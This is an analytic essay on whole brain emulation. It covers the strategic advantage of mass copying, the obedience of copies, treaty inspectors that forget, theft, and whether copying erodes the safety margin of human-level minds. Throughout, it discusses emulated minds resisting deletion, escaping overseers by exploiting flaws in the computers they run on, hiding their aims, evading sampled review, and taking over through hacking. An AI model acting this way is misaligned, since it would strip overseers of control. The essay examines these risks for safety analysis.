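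Most of the work on the Manhattan Project was industrial. In June 1944, the project employed about 129,000 people, of whom 84,500 were construction workers and 40,500 operated the plants. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, had at most a few thousand staff, including technicians. Even 5,000 scientists and research engineers across all sites would have been about 4 per cent of the workforce. By the end of 1945, the project had cost about $1.9 billion. About 84 per cent went to Oak Ridge and Hanford, the sites that produced uranium and plutonium, and about 8 per cent to Los Alamos and other research. If copying researchers had made all the research free, the project would still have cost about 92 per cent as much.

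More physicists, even a thousand copies of Fermi, would not necessarily have finished the uranium bomb sooner. Los Alamos completed the design in February 1945, and by early May everything was ready except the uranium. The enrichment plants did not deliver enough of it until July.

However, the scientists mattered much more than their share of the budget suggests. In 1944, Los Alamos discovered that plutonium made in reactors would not work in the simple bomb design planned for it. Without another design, Hanford's plutonium would have been useless. The laboratory reorganised and had a much more difficult design ready within about a year, which rescued a $390 million investment. The project also built three kinds of uranium plant because nobody knew which would work best. With more top researchers, it might have chosen sooner and avoided a lot of construction.

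The scientists' sympathies also affected how long the secret lasted. Shulman says that the project struggled to keep secrets from the Soviet Union because many nuclear scientists supported Communism, and that it kept them better from Nazi Germany. Soviet spies obtained the plutonium design, but the Soviet Union still had to build its own reactors and plants, and it did not test a bomb until August 1949, four years after the Americans. Emulation could spread much faster after a leak, since a rival that stole the software and already owned enough chips might be running copies within weeks.

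The United States' four-year monopoly on nuclear weapons did not give it control of the world. Miller notes that John von Neumann advocated a first strike on the Soviet Union, but the government did not attempt one. In 1947 it had only about a dozen bombs. An owner of emulations might likewise have a powerful invention but too few working examples of it to gain a decisive advantage.

### Power with and without factories

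A short lead is most useful in fields where research can produce results before the lead ends. Suppose copies make research and design ten times as fast but don't speed up construction or physical testing, and their owner has a 12-month lead. The times in this table are rough assumptions.

| Project | Ordinary research and design (months) | Building and testing (months) | Total with copies (months) |
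|---|---|---|---|
| Software for breaking into computers | 12 | 1 | 2.2 |
| More efficient emulation software | 12 | 3 | 4.2 |
| New chip made in an existing factory | 24 | 9 | 11.4 |
| New combat aircraft | 36 | 60 | 63.6 |

The copies save over 32 months on the aircraft and fewer than 11 on the intrusion software. But the software is ready almost ten months before the lead ends, while the aircraft is ready more than four years after, when rivals may have copies of their own. A first batch of the chip is ready just in time, but a new factory to produce it in quantity would take years longer.

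The early advantage would therefore be largest in work that needs little more than computers, such as finding security flaws, analysing intelligence, planning operations and trading in financial markets. Breaking into computers could matter most, because an owner could use it to steal from rival projects or sabotage them, which would extend its lead long enough for its own slower projects to produce results.

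Some of that work could also let an owner buy what it cannot make. Hanson points out that when firms need inputs from each other, some of the winner's gains go to its suppliers. A country that leads in emulation but imports its chips has to keep trading with the countries that make them, so it cannot easily treat those countries as enemies.

Emulations also depend on physical facilities to survive. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?*, an opinion piece about Hanson's book, warns that a few big bombs could destroy an entire population of emulations living in a handful of giant cities. Early copies would be just as exposed. If each of the largest data centres runs 35 copies, a group of 700 would occupy 20 such sites, all easy to find. Backups stored elsewhere would preserve the copies, but if the sites were destroyed, there would be nothing to run them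 on.

### Keeping control of the copies

Copies give their owner strategic capability only if they obey. Shulman's *"Evicting" Brain Emulations* raises this point against Hanson's account of a peaceful market. In its example, millions of copies of a programmer, Alice, specialise in a programming language that is then replaced by a new one. The company that owns the servers plans to delete the Alices and run copies of Bob instead. The Alices know this, and most other emulations expect the same to happen to them before long.

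Shulman saw two possible outcomes. In the first, the Alices resist, with plenty of allies, and the owners of capital lose their property. In the second, emulations are so controllable that whole clans accept deletion, and a government could use equally controllable emulations to take over the world.

The first half of this argument is strong, since legal ownership would be worth little against a majority with nothing to lose. The second half is too hasty. Emulations might obey a law that nearly everyone supported and still refuse to attack another country, just as people usually leave when a court evicts them but wouldn't necessarily fight a war for their landlord.

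A government could avoid depending on such general obedience by choosing particular people for its most sensitive posts. In his 2010 paper, Shulman proposes staffing an army, a civil service and a police force with short-lived copies of one emulation, all made from the same tested state. There could be as many of these officials as other residents. They could enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction or protect a liberal constitution, but they could equally make a totalitarian government permanent.

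Rulers today need the cooperation of many different people, some of whom may refuse. If each of 100 officers independently has an even chance of refusing an illegal order, at least one will almost certainly refuse. But if all 100 are copies of the same officer in the same situation, they could all make the same choice, leaving an even chance that none refuses.

The first emulations would leave far too little spare hardware to watch a whole population. A country of ten million people would need 200 billion chips to give each resident a watcher. But a few dozen identical officers in charge of missiles or a leader's guard would need only about a million chips, and those officers might be enough to protect a government from its own armed forces.

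Identical officials would be easier to deceive as a group than ordinary ones. An enemy that stole one guard's emulation file could try thousands of lies on copies of him until one worked, then use it on every guard on duty at once. The guards would have no warning, because none of them would remember the earlier attempts.

### Monitors that forget

Shulman's most constructive idea is to use emulations as treaty inspectors. Suppose two countries want to ban a dangerous technology but do not trust each other. Each needs to inspect the other's laboratories, and each fears that the other's inspectors will bring home military secrets. Unlike human inspectors, emulations can forget what they have seen, so they could check compliance without taking secrets home.

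Under his proposal, each country contributes copies from a clan it trusts to joint monitoring teams. The teams run inside a program that protects them from tampering and whose code both countries can read. All members see the same sensor data and test people throughout both countries for violations. Any member can alert the outside world independently, so neither country can suppress a report. Messages have to be short and public, which leaves little room for hidden codes. After each inspection, the program returns the monitors to an earlier saved state, so they lose everything they learned.

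Restricting reports to short messages can keep leaks very small. If a team may report only "compliant" or "violation", daily inspections reveal at most 365 bits of information a year, while a single page of text holds thousands.

The sensors are a weaker point. A host country could show the team a fake image of an empty laboratory, or tamper with the computers the team runs on, and readable code does not protect against either. The countries would probably still need human inspectors, or equipment they had built together. Monitors that forget each visit also cannot notice a suspicious pattern over several months. They could keep a joint record inside the protected program, but spies could then try to steal it.

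Even so, the proposal could allow some agreements that are impossible today. Shulman suggests extending it to many groups, which could together prevent the kind of race that Hanson and Miller feared. But both countries would need trustworthy emulations, and the race might be over before the second country had any.

### Theft, security and openness

Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) conclude in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* that the risk from brain emulation is closely tied to the balance between attackers and defenders in computer security. Emulation should be comparatively safe if owners can enforce their property rights in computing time. If computing time is easy to steal, emulation is more likely to destabilise relations between countries, because thieves could use the stolen time to run emulated workers.

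The first emulations would be somewhat protected from theft because a thief would struggle to run them. Thousands of hacked office computers would not be enough, so the thief would have to take over most of a data centre without anyone noticing. As emulations became cheaper to run, many more machines would be worth hijacking. This fits Eckersley and Sandberg's view that emulation would be safer if it arrived sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. They also suggest, with less confidence, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them.

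Thieves could also take the emulation itself. A file of 3.5 petabytes would take about a month to copy over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, which gives the owner a fair chance of noticing. Someone inside the building could copy it faster onto about 120 large disk drives. This would be worse than losing blueprints, because an engineer's emulation includes everything she knows about the project, written down or not. She might refuse to help the thieves, but they could restart her as often as they liked and try a different approach each time.

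Eckersley and Sandberg's advice on openness also depends on whether the computers that run emulations can be kept secure. If they can, making the technology open should make it safer, presumably because no group could then get far ahead. If insecurity is deep and unavoidable, openness may add to the danger, since anyone who could steal machines would already have the software to use them. Eckersley and Sandberg see some reason to expect that the computers can be secured, and tentatively recommend open scientific methods and open-source software.

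Openness would also create a risk before any emulation was finished. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that researchers cannot reach a whole emulation without first producing partial ones, which would give AI developers dangerous capabilities. A secretive project would at least slow the spread of these capabilities, but it would also gain a larger lead.

A project could compromise by publishing its methods and guarding its scans. Published methods would help rivals catch up and let outsiders look for security flaws. If the project published a scan of a leading engineer, anyone with enough chips could run copies of her, and she could not withdraw the scan.

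## Does copying remove the safety margin of a human-level start?

Some people hope that brain emulation will arrive before de novo AI because they expect it to be safer. The first emulations would be no more intelligent than the people they came from, and people have long experience of living with such minds. The safety margin is the time and control that this leaves society. Copying threatens that margin because a laboratory that can run one emulated engineer may soon be able to run ten thousand.

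### The argument and the objection

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers three possible advantages of emulation over AI: people would understand its abilities better, it would inherit human motives, and the change to a world with machine minds might be slower. Salamon makes a similar case in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Shulman. She thinks people could prepare more safety measures in advance for emulations than for AI, because emulations are more or less like humans. A 2011 mailing-list post, *Isn't Bostrom seriously bordering on the reactionary?*, calls human motivation "messy and unreliable, but also a fairly known factor".

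The argument runs as follows:

1. The first emulations are individually no abler than humans.
2. People know how to live with minds of that kind and how to oversee them.
3. So society has time to adapt before it faces anything more powerful.

The objection accepts that each emulation starts at human level but denies that this makes a group of them safe:

1. Copies of an emulation can soon be numerous.
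2. A numerous group can outperform the people who oversee it.
3. So the human level of each member gives no assurance about the group.

Advocates of emulation know about this problem. Salamon lists copying first among the reasons digital minds could change the world quickly. If hardware accumulates for years before the software works, she says, there could rapidly be billions of copies. She also calls emulation an unstable state, because emulated researchers could design AI faster than human ones. She claims only that our chances are probably better with emulations than without them.

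The objection does not require a collective superintelligence. A group that wants to escape control only has to beat its overseers at a few things, such as finding flaws in the computers it runs on. A hundred copies of a leading security engineer might beat a team of 20 ordinary ones at this. "Human-level" is also misleading when owners copy the best people, since each copy may be much more capable than the person watching it.

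### Motives, ability and time

The margin may consist of familiar motives, limited ability or time, and copying does not affect them equally.

Accurate copies start with the original's motives, so a thousand copies of an honest engineer would all be honest at first. Bostrom warns that reproducing a person's values might take a very accurate emulation. *Superintelligence 27*, the reading group's session on this part of his book, adds that it might take more accuracy than an emulation needs to be economically useful. An emulated engineer could then do her job well but lack the original's honesty.

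*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, the 2026 memo behind the earlier estimate of 20,000 chips per emulation, gives a biological reason to worry about this. The rules by which a brain changes over hours and days seem sensitive to small chemical differences. Antidepressants alter how people process emotions, and changing one amino acid in a single enzyme measurably affects how people think. If an emulation's rules were slightly wrong, every copy would have the same fault. The emulation might be coherent but differ from the original as a person does after long use of a drug. According to the memo, it is also quite possible that the emulation would be "effectively drunk or insane".

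The forum post mentioned earlier, which argues that emulation research is harmful, describes a related problem. If a team cannot measure how some part of the brain works, it may train an artificial network to do that part's job. The team can easily tell whether the network is useful, but not whether it works the way the original brain part did. The post gives the example of an emulation that is just like a human for 30 seconds and then slowly diverges as its inhuman way of learning takes effect. A short interview would not reveal this. If the change took a year of the emulation's time to appear, testers would need at least 73 days to see it, even if they ran the emulation at five times human speed. Testing a thousand copies at once would not make it appear sooner.

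Copying most reduces the safety margin that comes from limited ability. People know roughly what one chemist can do in a month, but nobody has seen what ten thousand copies of her can do. Bostrom similarly argues that we may know what an unmodified emulation can do without knowing how it will respond to changes meant to improve it.

Even when copied, each emulation still thinks like a human, so another expert could follow any single step of its work, which may not be true of work by a much smarter AI. But overseers would struggle to keep up with the volume. Suppose 5,000 copies run at five times human speed and do 25,000 hours of thinking every hour. If 250 people review recordings at normal speed, they can see 1 per cent of it. If they choose recordings at random, they have a 63 per cent chance of seeing at least one hour of a plot that takes 100 hours of thinking, but only a 10 per cent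 chance if the plot takes ten hours. They would also have to recognise what they saw, though AI tools could help by searching the recordings they don't review.

Time is harder to assess because the emulations may experience more of it than everyone else. Salamon imagines a country that is four years ahead of its nearest rival, as the United States was with the atomic bomb. If its emulations ran a thousand times as fast as people, they would have 4,000 years to design safety measures. In Bostrom's version, a six-month lead at 100,000 times human speed gives them 50,000 years. At five times human speed, which may be the most that early hardware allows, Salamon's four-year lead gives them 20 years and Bostrom's six-month lead gives them two and a half. Fast emulations could use the extra time to design better safeguards, but everyone outside the project, including legislatures and courts, would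 still have only four years or six months to adopt them.

### If hardware arrives last

If computing power is the last requirement to be met, the objection that copying removes the safety margin fails for a while, because there could be only a few copies at first. At the recent pace of AI chip sales, going from one copy to 1,000 would take about seven and a half years.

High running costs also make oversight cheap by comparison. If a copy costs $40,000 an hour to run, a human expert who watches it for $200 an hour adds only 0.5 per cent to the cost. If the cost of running the copy falls to $20 an hour, the expert costs ten times as much as the copy, and an owner with competitors will be tempted to stop paying for the expert. The safety margin could therefore disappear through ordinary cost-cutting, without any event to alert the public.

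This order of arrival should also give the most warning. Computing prices are public, so outsiders could estimate when a hundred copies would become affordable. But society benefits only if it uses the time. A government that waits until emulations visibly affect the economy will have wasted most of the years when they were rare and easy to monitor.

### If scanning or neuroscience arrives last

If the hardware is ready before the first emulation works, thousands of copies may be running soon afterward. Each copy is still at human level, and people may know how to oversee one. The safety argument fails because that knowledge does not extend to overseeing thousands, and society has little time to learn.

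A participant in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* explains why emulation could produce such a jump. Most technologies improve gradually because people design them step by step, whereas emulation takes a finished design from nature. Suppose an advanced civilisation kept its nanotechnology locked up nearby. Better lock-picking tools would give us no nanotechnology until we opened the lock, and then we might have a great deal. For a similar reason, *Superintelligence 27* doubts that the change would be slower with emulation than with AI. Bostrom thinks emulation might leave less spare hardware because it needs more computing power than AI for the same work, but he is also unsure that the change would be slower.

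The amount of warning depends on which technology arrives last. Scanning a human brain would be hard to hide. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, scanning one in a year would take about 16,000 microscopes and 1,000 to 2,000 laboratory workers. A government that noticed an order for that many microscopes would have time to prepare.

Late progress in neuroscience would be harder to predict. Bostrom points out that even just before success, it might be difficult to tell how many flaws remained in the models or how long they would take to fix. A team could spend years with emulations that forget everything within hours, then correct the last faulty learning rule and have a working emulation of a chemist within a week. If the team already owned enough chips, it could be running thousands of copies of her a week later.

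The owner could still run one copy for a year before making more. This would restore much of the lost time, but nothing about the emulation requires it, and an owner who feared a rival would have a strong reason not to wait.

### If de novo AI is already stronger

If AI is already much more capable than people when the first emulation works, both the argument and the objection matter much less. A group of copies may be unable to outperform its overseers, who have stronger AI to help them. But emulations give society no extra time to adapt, because AI already sets the pace of change.

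This case currently looks most likely. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* argues that even with help from superintelligent AI, the first emulation would take at least six months and probably over a year, because researchers would still have to grow cells, test the method on mice and scan a human brain.

Advocates might answer that copies of trusted people could oversee the AI. The memo casts doubt on this because the copies would arrive late, cost far more than human staff and think only a few times faster. The memo also argues that developers can see much more of what happens inside a language model than inside a person, and have put far more effort into testing the model. The cost argument is convincing, since people with AI tools could do most of the same oversight for much less money. The trust argument is weaker, because developers may be able to inspect a model's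 internal workings and still not know how it will behave in a new situation.

The Foresight Institute, which promotes research on emerging technologies, suggests a different benefit, that emulation could teach us enough about human nature to help align AI with human values. This might need only a few copies, so the copying objection is weak here. The memo replies that language models already contain detailed information about human values, that researchers can interview living people, and that the emulations would probably come too late.

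A worldwide pause in AI development could make emulations relevant again. The memo models a pause with a constant risk of collapse. If the pause lasts 12 months on average and emulation takes 12 months, the chance that it holds long enough is about 37 per cent. Spending $100 million on emulation research beforehand might save about 0.3 months, which would raise that chance by less than one percentage point. Extending the average pause to 24 months would instead raise the chance to 61 per cent. These rough figures suggest that people who want emulations to arrive in time should put more effort into making a pause last than into speeding up the research.

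Partial emulations could also bring stronger AI sooner, so the forum post argues that solving anywhere between 5 and 95 per cent of the problems of emulation would be quite bad. The memo estimates that $100 million of emulation research would speed up AI by only about a day. It relies on how little neuroscience has contributed to AI so far, which the post attributes to neuroscience not having progressed very far. The two claims could therefore both be true, since a project that nearly succeeded could be dangerous even if an average one was harmless.

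### Two transitions

Even if emulation comes first, AI will probably follow, and society will have to survive both changes. If e is the risk of catastrophe when emulations arrive, and a is the risk when AI arrives in a world that already has them, then

total risk = 1 − (1 − e)(1 − a)

Suppose the risk would be 20 per cent if AI came first, and that having emulations would reduce it to 10 per cent. If the arrival of emulations carries its own risk of 8 per cent, the total is 17.2 per cent, so emulation first is safer. If mass copying raises that 8 per cent to 15, the total is 23.5 per cent and emulation first is more dangerous. The two orders are equally risky when the risk from the arrival of emulations is about 11 per cent. Nobody knows the real values, but fairly small changes in that risk can reverse the conclusion.

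Copying affects both e and a. Large numbers of fast copies make the arrival of emulations more dangerous, but these copies are also the researchers who are supposed to make AI safe. Salamon's 4,000 years and Bostrom's 50,000 both depend on plenty of fast hardware, which also allows sudden mass copying. If hardware is scarce, emulations arrive gradually but add little to what human safety researchers can do. Advocates therefore cannot count on both a slow arrival and thousands of years of safety research, unless an owner with abundant hardware agrees to use it almost entirely for that research.

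Bostrom finds the balance very unclear. He thinks the emulation-first path should appeal only to people who are quite pessimistic about humanity's ability to manage the arrival of AI.

### Safeguards against mass copying

An owner does not have to run every copy the hardware allows. Advocates of emulation can point to several safeguards, and each depends partly on what emulations are like and partly on what people enforce.

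| Safeguard | What emulations provide | What people have to enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on copying | Nothing, since copying is easy | A maximum that applies to every owner |
| Licensed hardware | A need for many chips, at least at first | Inspection of data centres and software |
| Oversight by other copies | Recordings, pauses and saved states | Independence of the overseers and control of the machines |
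| Trustworthy originals | The original's character, if the emulation is accurate | A good method of choosing people |

A limit on the number of copies is weaker than it looks, because 100 copies at five times human speed do the work of 500 people. A limit on hardware has a similar weakness, because better software lets the same chips run more copies. A licence for four million chips covers 100 copies if each needs 40,000 chips, but 200 if better software halves that number. At five times human speed, those 200 copies do the work of 1,000 people. A regulator would do better to limit the total hours of emulated work, but it would then have to inspect what the chips were doing as well as count them, and other countries would have to do the same.

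Oversight by other copies could keep pace with a growing group. Bostrom describes a hierarchy with one overseer for every two workers, one senior overseer for every two overseers, and so on. Overseers never outnumber workers, because 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … adds up to 1, so the arrangement at most doubles the computing required. Overseers could record everything their subordinates did, pause them, or return them to an earlier state. A project with no close rival could probably afford this, but an owner in a competitive market might not survive doubling its costs.

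The choice of overseers matters as much as their number. Copies from an earlier saved state could notice how the workers had changed, but they would share any fault that the emulation had from the beginning. Bostrom suggests that engineers trying to make emulations smarter should test each alteration on a few copies and have unaltered copies examine them before altering any more. He warns that the examiners would have to test for abilities beyond their own, and that altered copies might hide their aims.

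Overseers from another clan would be more likely to notice faults that date from the scan, but a second clan needs a second scan, which could take another year. An owner might therefore have no independent overseers in the first months, when they would be most useful.

Bostrom admits that his hierarchy sounds like a horrible labour camp. He would accept only volunteers, let them withdraw at any time, give them comfortable surroundings and rest, and store terminated copies with a promise to restart them later. These measures would use more computing time, so they would be hard to maintain under competition. Salamon thinks moral objections could prevent such close control.

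### Trusted people in unusual positions

A project could scan only people with long records of honesty and restraint. Accurate emulations would start with the same character. But those records come from ordinary life, where colleagues can object and the law can punish misconduct. Bostrom notes that humans can be selfish and cruel, and that it may be hard to predict how even a very virtuous person would act in alien circumstances with a chance to dominate the world. The forum post against emulation research also raises the concern that an emulated person would be both very powerful and cut off from humanity, though it concludes that the risk would probably be worth taking, given the danger from AI.

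People with unusual power have often abused it, so an emulation's familiar motives are only partly reassuring. Societies have learned to restrain powerful people, but they rely partly on ageing and on officials who may refuse an order. These restraints might fail against a clan of copies, which could escape ageing by restarting from a saved state and could fill the offices with its own members.

Asking for volunteers may increase the risk of copying someone dangerous. Suppose one candidate in 100 would abuse great power, and that such people are ten times as likely as others to volunteer for mass copying. About 9 per cent of the volunteers would then be dangerous. A test that rejected nine-tenths of the dangerous volunteers and one-tenth of the others would only bring the share back to about 1 per cent.

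If each original has a 1 per cent chance of being dangerous, copying only one person carries a 1 per cent chance that every copy is dangerous. Copying ten people raises the chance that at least one original is dangerous to about 10 per cent, but a dangerous original would supply only a tenth of the copies. Using ten originals is safer if the copies of the other nine can contain the dangerous copies.

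Competition would continue to favour ambition after the scans. Suppose two clans start with 100 copies each. One adds members whenever it can and doubles each year, while the other is content to stay at 100. After seven years, the ambitious clan makes up 99 per cent of the population, even if nobody in either clan has changed their mind. Salamon accepts that a single clan could take over by economic means or by hacking, and that competition could cause emulations to lose human values. A limit on clan size would prevent the ambitious clan from crowding out the other, but that clan would have the most reason to oppose it.

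Trustworthy copies also do not protect against an untrustworthy owner. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from Forethought, lists takeover by the people who control superintelligence as a separate risk from takeover by AI, and the same distinction applies to a large group of emulations. An owner may call a copy trustworthy because it always obeys, but the public would be safer with copies that refused to help the owner seize power. If the owner alone chooses whom to scan, the owner will probably favor obedient people. A government that wanted copies willing to refuse would need a say in that choice before the first scan, because the owner could begin copying as soon as the emulation worked.
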